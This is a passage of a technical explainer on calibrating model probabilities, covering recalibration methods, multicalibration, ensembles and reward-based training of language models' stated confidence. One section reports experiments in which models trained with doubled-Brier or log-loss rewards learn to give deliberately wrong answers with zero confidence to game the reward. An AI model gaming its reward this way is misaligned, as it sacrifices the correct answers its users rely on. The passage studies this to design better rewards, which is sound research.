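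Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and constant, but the fitted multipliers were nearly equal across classes. These networks were therefore overconfident in roughly the same way for every class, so one number can fix the error. Histogram binning and isotonic regression had to correct each class separately, which left less data for each correction. They could also change the model's top prediction and so reduce accuracy.

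### Where one number is too few

Some models' errors have a more complicated shape. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, Muki and Owolabi (2026) asked four small open language models to sort reports of violence and unrest in Nigeria and Cameroon into six categories, such as battles, protests and violence against civilians. The models were overconfident. Temperature scaling lowered their Brier scores by less than 0.001 on average, while isotonic regression lowered them by 27.7% for Cameroon and 17.2% for Nigeria.

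The fitted isotonic curves show why. For reports from Cameroon, a Llama model's curve mapped every original confidence below 80% to about 15%. Temperature scaling could not do this, because even an extremely high temperature only makes the six categories equally likely, which leaves the favoured one at 17%. A temperature high enough to bring 79% close to 17% would also flatten the higher forecasts, where the model was more often right.

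Isotonic regression can never worsen the Brier score on the cases used to fit it, so its improvement on those cases usually overstates its improvement on new ones. The calibration curve is still worth checking before choosing between isotonic regression and temperature scaling. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, is enough if the curve is simply too flat, but it will leave most of the error uncorrected if the curve has a long level stretch or a sudden step.

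### How much held-out data?

The amount of data needed depends on the method and the size of the error. The running table's slope has a standard error of 0.15. With 2,500 similar forecasts it would be 0.03, and we would know the right correction for a 90% forecast to within about 2 percentage points.

A very large calibration error can be reduced with far fewer cases. Wu and colleagues applied isotonic regression to the confidence that five language models stated on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. They fitted it on 1,000 questions and tested it on another 1,000, where the ECE fell from 61–89% to 1.5–6%. They repeated the correction for one model with fewer held-out questions.

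| Held-out questions | ECE on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| 10 | 24% |
| 25 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 250 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 6% |

A correction based on only ten questions removed more than half of the error, because ten were enough to show that the model was usually wrong. The slight rise between 50 and 100 questions is probably due to chance. A model whose confidence was only 5 points too high would need many more questions before the correction did more good than harm.

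Very accurate models cause a different problem. If a classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out cases, log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, so choosing the temperature by minimizing log loss would make the model completely certain of every answer. A classifier with 98% accuracy has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 held-out cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either keeping the temperature at 1 or above, so that scaling can't increase the model's confidence, or adding a small penalty that keeps the temperature away from zero.

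### Errors hidden inside the bins

A low ECE after recalibration can be misleading, because errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a bin. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that binning a model's forecasts can only lower their true calibration error. In one of its experiments, an ImageNet classifier was recalibrated with Platt scaling and its error was measured on 25,000 photographs. With 15 bins, the typical gap appeared to be about 2 percentage points, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large. Finer bins also add chance error, so one can't simply add bins until the measured error stops rising. For a correction with continuous output, such as Platt or temperature scaling, no number of bins guarantees that the measured error is close to the true one.

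Histogram binning avoids this problem because its output takes only a few values, and we can count how often the event follows each one. But it needs on the order of B/ε² cases to reach a calibration error of ε with B bins, while Platt scaling needs on the order of 1/ε² if its formula fits. The paper combines the two methods in the scaling-binning calibrator.

1. Fit a smooth correction, such as Platt scaling, on one part of the held-out data.
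2. Use a second part to choose bins that each contain the same number of corrected forecasts.
3. In each bin, average the corrected forecasts from a third part, and output that average for every future case in the bin.

The third step averages forecasts, whereas histogram binning averages outcomes. If ten forecasts are spread between 80% and 90%, their average has a typical error of about 1 point, but the average of their yes-or-no outcomes has a typical error of 11 points. The combined method therefore needs only about 1/ε² + B cases to reach an error of ε with B bins. For 100 bins and an error of 2 points, ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs 2,600 cases, while histogram binning needs 250,000.

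In an experiment with 1,000 held-out photographs and 100 bins for each of ten classes, the scaling-binning calibrator had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. On ImageNet its error was one-fifth as large. The calibrator still depends on the smooth correction in its first step, because if Platt's formula has the wrong shape for the model, averaging its output within bins won't correct the mismatch.

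### When the cases change

A correction that is exactly right for the held-out cases can still be wrong for the cases the model is used on. In the example of the worse measuring instrument, the model was perfectly calibrated with the original instrument, so held-out cases measured with that instrument would give a temperature of 1. The right temperature for the worse instrument is 2, which we couldn't have learned from the old data.

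Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this on a large scale. They fitted temperatures on ordinary data, then tested them on photographs with common kinds of damage, such as blur and noise. They also tested models that predict clicks on online advertisements, using increasingly corrupted data. The table gives the ECE across the damaged versions. An ensemble here is the average of ten separately trained networks.

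| Test | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet photographs, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| Advertisement clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling still helped on damaged photographs, because the networks were overconfident before the damage and even more so after it. But with a fixed temperature, calibration still worsened as accuracy fell, and the ECE was at least 0.18 in the worst quarter of the CIFAR-10 tests. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse. Ensembles were better calibrated on the damaged photographs, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit. One network of twice the width did not have the same effect, so the ensembles' advantage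 didn't come simply from their size.

Forecasts of real events show the same problem. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) asked language models for probabilities on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on 1,917 questions that resolved between April and July 2025, and tested them on 1,614 later ones. They then applied the same corrections to 3,208 questions from Kalshi.

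| Model and questions | Uncorrected ECE | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.152 |

The corrections improved calibration on later questions from the same platforms but worsened it on Kalshi. Different base rates could explain this. If events happen less often on two platforms than a model predicts, the correction lowers its forecasts, which will then be too low on a third platform where events are more common.

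Refitting the correction on labelled cases from the new setting solves this, and a method with one or two parameters doesn't need many of them. At the second clinic, a few hundred patients with known diagnoses would be enough to show that the base rate is higher. Without any outcomes from the new setting, we can't check whether the old correction still applies.

### What a correction cannot add

All of these methods correct a case using only its original forecast, so they can't separate cases that the model gave the same forecast. If the correction never falls as the forecast rises, it can't reverse the order of two cases, though it can give them the same value, as binning does.

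Both corrections improved the Brier score of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts on Metaculus and Polymarket from 0.146 to 0.129, but neither changed how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. Before and after correction, a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't about 72% of the time.

Wu and colleagues measured how useful the corrected confidence was for deciding when to trust an answer. In their scoring scheme, a user accepts an answer only if the stated confidence reaches a threshold t. An accepted answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses t/(1 − t) points if it is wrong, while a rejected answer scores 0. They average the score over all thresholds between 0 and 1. On SimpleQA, the five models scored between −3.86 and −0.66 before correction and between 0 and 0.03 after it, compared with 0 for rejecting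 every answer.

The correction thus prevented large losses but added almost nothing else. One of the models, Llama 3.3, answered about 19% of the questions correctly. A constant confidence of 19% would have scored 0.020, and the model's confidence after isotonic regression scored 0.024. The corrected confidence was accurate on average but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

A curve fitted to the forecasts alone cannot improve discrimination, so a correction that does must use other information. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model, with one billion parameters, to read the question as well as the forecast and produce a new probability. The training data were 7,824 resolved questions and people's forecasts on them. For Claude Sonnet 4, the correction improved discrimination slightly, from 72% to 74%, and lowered the Brier score to 0.125. It also transferred to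 questions from Kalshi, where it reduced Qwen3-32B's ECE from 0.097 to 0.059.

### Correcting many groups at once

Multicalibration also uses information about each case. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to prevent errors that cancel between groups, as when a lender gives everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying. Those forecasts are calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would refuse members who are very likely to repay.

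Multicalibration is defined for a collection of groups, which may overlap, such as all the groups we can describe with up to four yes-or-no facts about a person. A model is multicalibrated to within α if, in every group and at every predicted probability, the average true probability is within α of the predicted one. The definition ignores very small sets of cases, where an error would be hard to detect.

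We can reach this standard by repeatedly correcting whatever errors remain.

1. Start with the finished model's predictions, rounded to a grid such as multiples of 1%.
2. For each group and each stated probability, compare the prediction with how often the event happened among those cases.
3. If the difference is larger than α in any sufficiently large set, move the predictions for that set to the observed frequency.
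4. Check all the groups again, because the change may have affected others that overlap with it, and stop when no large error remains.

The 2,000 patients from the section on reading curves had predicted risks of 20% and 60%, which were right overall but wrong for those with a particular medical history. Suppose the groups are all patients and patients with the history, and α is 1 point. Among patients with the history and a predicted risk of 20%, 38% had complications, so we raise their predictions to 38%. We likewise raise the 60% predictions for patients with the history to 78%. The remaining predictions of 20% and 60% are now 2 points too high, so the next round lowers them to 18% and 58%. The model now makes four different forecasts instead of two, and its discrimination and calibration have both improved. The Brier score falls by 0.0036.

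The procedure must end, because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. If a set contains a share w of all cases and its predictions are off by d on average, correcting them lowers the expected Brier score by w × d². The score can't fall below zero, so if every set we correct has at least a share w of the cases and is off by at least α, there can be at most 1/(wα²) corrections. With α = 5 points and w = 1%, that is 40,000, although a model that starts out reasonably accurate would need far fewer. The same argument shows that multicalibration doesn't reduce accuracy, as measured by squared error. The argument assumes that we know the frequencies exactly, but in practice we have to estimate them from data.

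Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that the number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a million groups require about twice as many cases as a thousand. Small groups require much more data. In the simplest version of their bound, halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the number of cases by 64, though they also prove a better bound. Each check depends on earlier corrections, so reusing the same data can lead to overfitting. They control this with techniques from research on data privacy.

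Computing time is another limit. The basic procedure checks every group in every round, which is impractical with billions of groups. A faster method would have to find a miscalibrated group without listing them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this is as hard as the well-known learning problem of finding a simple rule that predicts noisy outcomes slightly better than chance, whenever such a rule exists. Efficient methods are known for some kinds of rule but not for others, so developers still have to decide which groups to check.

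## Can training be changed to give calibrated probabilities?

Changes to training can greatly reduce miscalibration, but recalibrating the finished model often gives much of the same improvement with less computation. A training change is still worthwhile for a model that will be recalibrated if it also improves discrimination, as averaging several networks does. For language models trained with reinforcement learning, adding a proper scoring rule to the reward makes stated confidence much better calibrated on the training tasks, but large calibration errors can remain on new tasks.

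### Smaller weights and earlier stopping

Maximum likelihood often makes a model overconfident by making its weights too large. A weight penalty counteracts this by minimising

average log loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights),

where the developer chooses λ. In the earlier example with ten training cases that all agreed, log loss alone pushed the single weight w towards infinity. With the penalty, the minimum is where 1/(1 + e^w) = λw.

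| λ | Fitted confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 100% |
| 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.0455 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 76% |

The favoured label is right in 90% of new cases, so the ideal λ would be 0.0455, but nobody could learn that from ten cases that all have the same label. Developers therefore choose λ using held-out data.

Berta and colleagues show that in logistic regression with many inputs, the λ with the best calibration is generally not the one with the best discrimination. If the two classes are equally common and their inputs are normally distributed, with means symmetric around zero, dividing the logits by the right temperature removes all the miscalibration without changing discrimination. We can then choose λ for discrimination alone. A weight penalty still helps after recalibration if it improves the direction of the weight vector, but shrinking the vector only rescales the logits, which the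 temperature can do instead.

Early stopping ends training when the log loss on held-out data is lowest, before the weights grow too large. This point is a compromise between calibration and discrimination. Suppose the held-out loss is 0.30 after 40 passes through the data and 0.35 after 100, but temperature scaling would lower these to 0.28 and 0.25. Ordinary early stopping would keep the first model, although the second is better once recalibrated. Berta and colleagues propose fitting a temperature after every pass and keeping the model with the lowest loss after scaling.

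They tested this on two image networks and three data sets, with ten training runs for each combination. Temperature scaling lowered the test log loss of models chosen by ordinary early stopping, and the new stopping rule lowered it further. The new rule also worked more consistently than choosing the pass with the best accuracy. On tables of numbers and categories, it helped on most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases, but the results for smaller ones were noisy and unclear. The rule adds little time because fitting one temperature is fast.

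### Label smoothing and focal loss

With K classes and a smoothing level ε, label smoothing lowers the target for the correct label from 1 to 1 − ε + ε/K and raises the target for every other label from 0 to ε/K. In the ten-case example, 10% smoothing gives a target of 95%, so the weight stops growing at about 2.9.

Focal loss changes the penalty instead of the targets. If the model gives the correct class a probability q, the loss is

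−(1 − q)^γ ln q,

where γ is usually a small number such as 2. The first factor shrinks towards zero as q rises, so the model gains little from becoming more confident about cases it already gets right. At a confidence of 99%, the pressure to raise the logit further is over 3,000 times weaker with γ = 2 than with ordinary log loss.

Label smoothing and focal loss generally don't give the lowest expected loss when the forecast equals the true probability. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the expected loss under label smoothing is lowest at a forecast of (1 − ε)p + ε/2, where ε is the amount of smoothing. For focal loss, we can find the best forecast numerically.

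| True probability | Best forecast, log loss | Best forecast, 10% smoothing | Best forecast, focal loss with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 68% | 58% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% | 69% |
| 99% | 99% | 94% | 85% |

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, both methods would therefore cause underconfidence. They improve calibration when they happen to offset a similar amount of overconfidence. This fits the earlier finding that the one strongly underconfident family of image classifiers was also the only one trained with label smoothing.

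Recalibration may make these training methods redundant, because it estimates the necessary correction from held-out data. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Deng-Bao Wang and colleagues found that changing the training loss can improve a model's calibration before recalibration but not after it.

### Penalising miscalibration directly

Another approach keeps the log loss and adds a penalty for miscalibration. ECE itself is hard to use as a penalty. A forecast's bin stays the same until the forecast crosses a boundary and then changes abruptly, so gradient descent can't learn from it. In 2021, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, solved this by letting each forecast belong partly to several bins. A forecast c belongs to the bin with centre ξ in proportion to

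exp(−(c − ξ)² / T),

where T controls how far the forecast spreads. With 15 bins and T = 0.01, a forecast of 70% counts 38% towards its own bin, 24% towards each neighbour and the rest towards bins further away. With T = 0.0001, it counts almost entirely towards its own. The soft-binned ECE then compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, using these shares as weights.

A second penalty, soft AvUC, applies to predictions that are right but uncertain or wrong but certain. An earlier version worsened networks' calibration. It gave less weight to a wrong answer as the network's confidence in it rose, so the network could reduce the penalty by becoming more confident in its mistakes. Karandikar and colleagues removed that weighting.

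On the CIFAR-100 photographs, their method cut ECE by 82% compared with ordinary training. Accuracy fell by 0.7% of its original value, which would take a network from 75% to about 74.5%. ECE was also 70% lower than after ordinary training followed by recalibration. By these figures, recalibration alone removed only about 40% of the error, far less than temperature scaling had removed from the 110-layer networks of 2017, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of the new penalties.

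The penalties also reduced ECE when the researchers recalibrated both sets of networks, which seems to contradict the 2021 finding about changed losses. The reductions were large relative to the variation between results, but this doesn't show how many percentage points ECE fell. ECE also ignores discrimination. Comparing held-out log loss after recalibration would be a better test, because it would show whether the penalties had improved the forecasts in a way that recalibration alone could not.

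A penalty computed on the training data has the same weakness as log loss. Once a network has memorised its training images, its confidence and accuracy on them are both 100%, so the penalty is zero. Karandikar and colleagues report that their penalties can still help if the training schedule is modified. On photographs with added damage, they found that losses designed for calibration generally did better than log loss followed by temperature scaling, although their own penalties were not always the best.

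### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Each network fits partly different chance patterns, so their predictions tend to differ where the evidence is weak. Suppose each of five networks always gives 99% to either "dry" or "rain" and 1% to the other. If all five give 99% to "dry", the average for "dry" is 99%. If only four do, the average is 79%, and if only three do, 60%.

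The average forecast also has a better Brier score than the networks have on average, whatever happens. If the forecasts are p₁ to p_m, with average p̄, then

average of (p_i − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (p_i − p̄)².

The last term measures how much the networks' predictions differ and is never negative. When four networks predict 99% and one predicts 1%, it is 0.15. The formula holds for any set of forecasts, so averaging still helps even after we recalibrate each network. Recalibrating a single network changes all its 99% predictions to the same number, but an ensemble can distinguish cases where the networks agree from cases where they don't.

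Averaging calibrated forecasts can cause underconfidence, as in the earlier example of two forecasters with independent evidence, so an ensemble may itself need recalibrating. However, ensembles were better calibrated than temperature-scaled networks on damaged photographs in tests by Ovadia and colleagues. The main drawback of ensembles is that five networks take about five times as much computing to train and run as one.

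### Making honest confidence pay

Rewarding a language model only for correct answers does not encourage it to state calibrated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) subtract the Brier score from this reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A model that states confidence q receives a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is right and −q² if it is wrong.

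Suppose the model's answer is right 60% of the time. Without the Brier term, its expected reward is 0.6 whatever confidence it states. With the term, the expected reward is

0.6 − 0.6(1 − q)² − 0.4q² = 0.36 − (q − 0.6)².

| Stated confidence | Expected reward, correctness only | Expected reward with Brier term |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
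| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 |

For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues also had to keep the model from giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would get a perfect Brier score. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the expected reward is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability.

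### When a wrong answer pays better

Other scoring rules can undermine this second incentive. The table gives the expected reward for an honest answer when we add a Brier term, a Brier term with double weight, or a log-loss term to the correctness reward. Under all three, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

| Chance of being right | Brier term | Doubled Brier term | Log-loss term |
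|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With a doubled Brier term, the model gets more reward on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. With a log-loss term, the threshold is about 65%.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn to do this. The researchers trained three small models with various rewards. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the paragraphs to make certain questions harder.

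| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log-loss term | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some of the models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the doubled Brier term and the log-loss term both reduced accuracy to nearly zero. But on an easier set of problems, the doubled Brier term had almost no effect, even on questions the model got right only about a third of the time. An incentive to answer wrongly therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do so.

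Reducing the weight of the log-loss term to about 0.19 prevented the problem, because a deliberately wrong answer then gets a higher reward only when the chance of being right is below about 1.3%. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse. These mostly shifted the models' errors in the intended direction. Rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. One of the rewards with the heaviest penalties for overconfidence reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, although in theory the model could not gain by answering wrongly.

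### What the Brier term achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen base model with 7 billion parameters on a similar version of HotpotQA, then tested it on that dataset and six other question sets. They compared RLCR with ordinary training for correctness, and with an alternative that needs more computation, in which a second language model learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

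| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the measured calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, its ECE was less than half that of the model trained for correctness, but still seven times higher than on HotpotQA. With training on mathematics instead, RLCR reduced ECE on mathematics problems from 0.26 to 0.10. The second model also achieved 0.10 but was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, giving a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR.

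The fall in ECE overstates how much RLCR adds beyond recalibration. The model trained for correctness was right 63% of the time on HotpotQA, so stating 63% confidence for every answer would have made it calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.233. RLCR scored 0.21, an improvement of only about 0.02. But recalibration could not have produced that improvement, because the model trained for correctness stated no higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones.

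RLCR also makes responses longer, because the model analyses its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Responses on HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training. Without the analysis, the RLCR model used 113 tokens and its ECE rose only to 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

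The researchers also used the better confidence estimates to choose among several sampled answers to a question. Weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence produced the right answer more often than an ordinary majority vote. But on unfamiliar tasks, the model's stated confidence in incompatible answers often added up to more than 100%.

### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that using one reward for both accuracy and calibration creates a conflict. If an overconfident model is more confident when it is right, a training step that raises its accuracy also tends to raise its confidence, and a step that lowers its confidence tends to lower its accuracy. Their method, DCPO, uses separate rewards. It rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness, and rewards only the tokens that state the confidence for being close to a target. The target combines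 whether the answer was right with the share of right answers among eight attempts at the same question.

In tests of Qwen3-8B on five sets of competition and other mathematics problems, DCPO lowered the model's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as with ordinary training for correctness. RLCR gave a similar ECE of 0.139 but a lower accuracy of 56.5%. Using DCPO's rewards without separating them doubled ECE to 0.258 and reduced accuracy to 57.3%.

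Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule, because it uses the absolute gap between stated confidence and a target instead of the squared gap. Suppose a model is right in 60% of its attempts but can't tell which ones, and the target is the average of that accuracy and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The target is then 0.8 after a right answer and 0.3 after a wrong one. Always stating 80% gives an average gap of 0.20, while stating the true 60% gives 0.24, so the reward favors overconfidence. The method worked well in these experiments, but its reward does not guarantee calibration.

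The evidence on whether RLCR reduces accuracy is also mixed. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, its accuracy on one competition was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for ordinary training, but that competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested the same methods on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, and found no loss of accuracy. RLCR's accuracy was 65.3% on mathematics, compared with 64.2% for ordinary training, and the two were nearly equal on the other questions.

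### Confidence levels that training never tries

Wang and colleagues found that RLCR can leave a model seriously overconfident. After they used it to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the model's average confidence still exceeded its accuracy by 23 percentage points on MinervaMath, a set of hard science and mathematics problems. The gap was 29 points on a set of reasoning puzzles and 52 points on NQOpen, a set of factual questions.

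They trace this to how the model states confidence before training. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the rewards for responses it produces, so it can't reinforce a confidence level the model never states. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on certain questions, but states 95% confidence in 99 of every 100 attempts and 30% in the other one. In a batch of eight attempts, there is a 92% chance that the model never states the calibrated value of 30%. On average, the push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated the two values equally often.

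Their remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning begins.

1. Sample 50 answers to each training question and check which are right.
2. Replace the stated confidence in each answer with the average of two numbers, the share of the 50 answers that were right and 1 or 0 for whether this one was.
3. Choose equally many examples for every confidence level, so that the model practises using the whole range.
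4. Train the model to state these values after all the answers, but to imitate the reasoning only when the answer was right.

For each question, the average value from step 2 across all the answers equals the share that were right, so the targets are correct on average. The table shows the ECE of RLCR with and without this preparation.

| Test questions | RLCR | Fine-tuning, then RLCR |
|---|---|---|
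| MinervaMath | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 0.291 | 0.078 |
| NQOpen | 0.524 | 0.309 |
| Average of eight mathematics sets | 0.145 | 0.086 |
| Average of eight other sets | 0.312 | 0.182 |

Fine-tuning also reduced the average ECE of four other confidence-training methods, including DCPO, without reducing average accuracy for any of them. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model before RLCR, calibration improved, but accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR alone. They used uncertainty analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, whereas Wang and colleagues used the model's own answers, which may have disturbed its existing abilities less.

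The preparation roughly doubles the computing time. Sampling the answers took about 147 GPU-hours and the fine-tuning about 9, compared with 127 for RLCR itself. Developers can reuse the sampled answers in later training runs, and sampling ten answers per question instead of 50 would cut the sampling time to about 32 GPU-hours.

Even with fine-tuning, the calibration learned on mathematics carried over only partly to other subjects. Wang and colleagues had the model withhold its less confident answers so that the error rate among the rest was statistically guaranteed to stay below 20%. They then measured how many questions it could still answer. On the eight question sets outside mathematics, the model trained with RLCR alone would have had to withhold every answer, because no confidence threshold met the limit. With fine-tuning before RLCR, it could answer 20% of the questions. It could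 have answered about 55% if its confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one.
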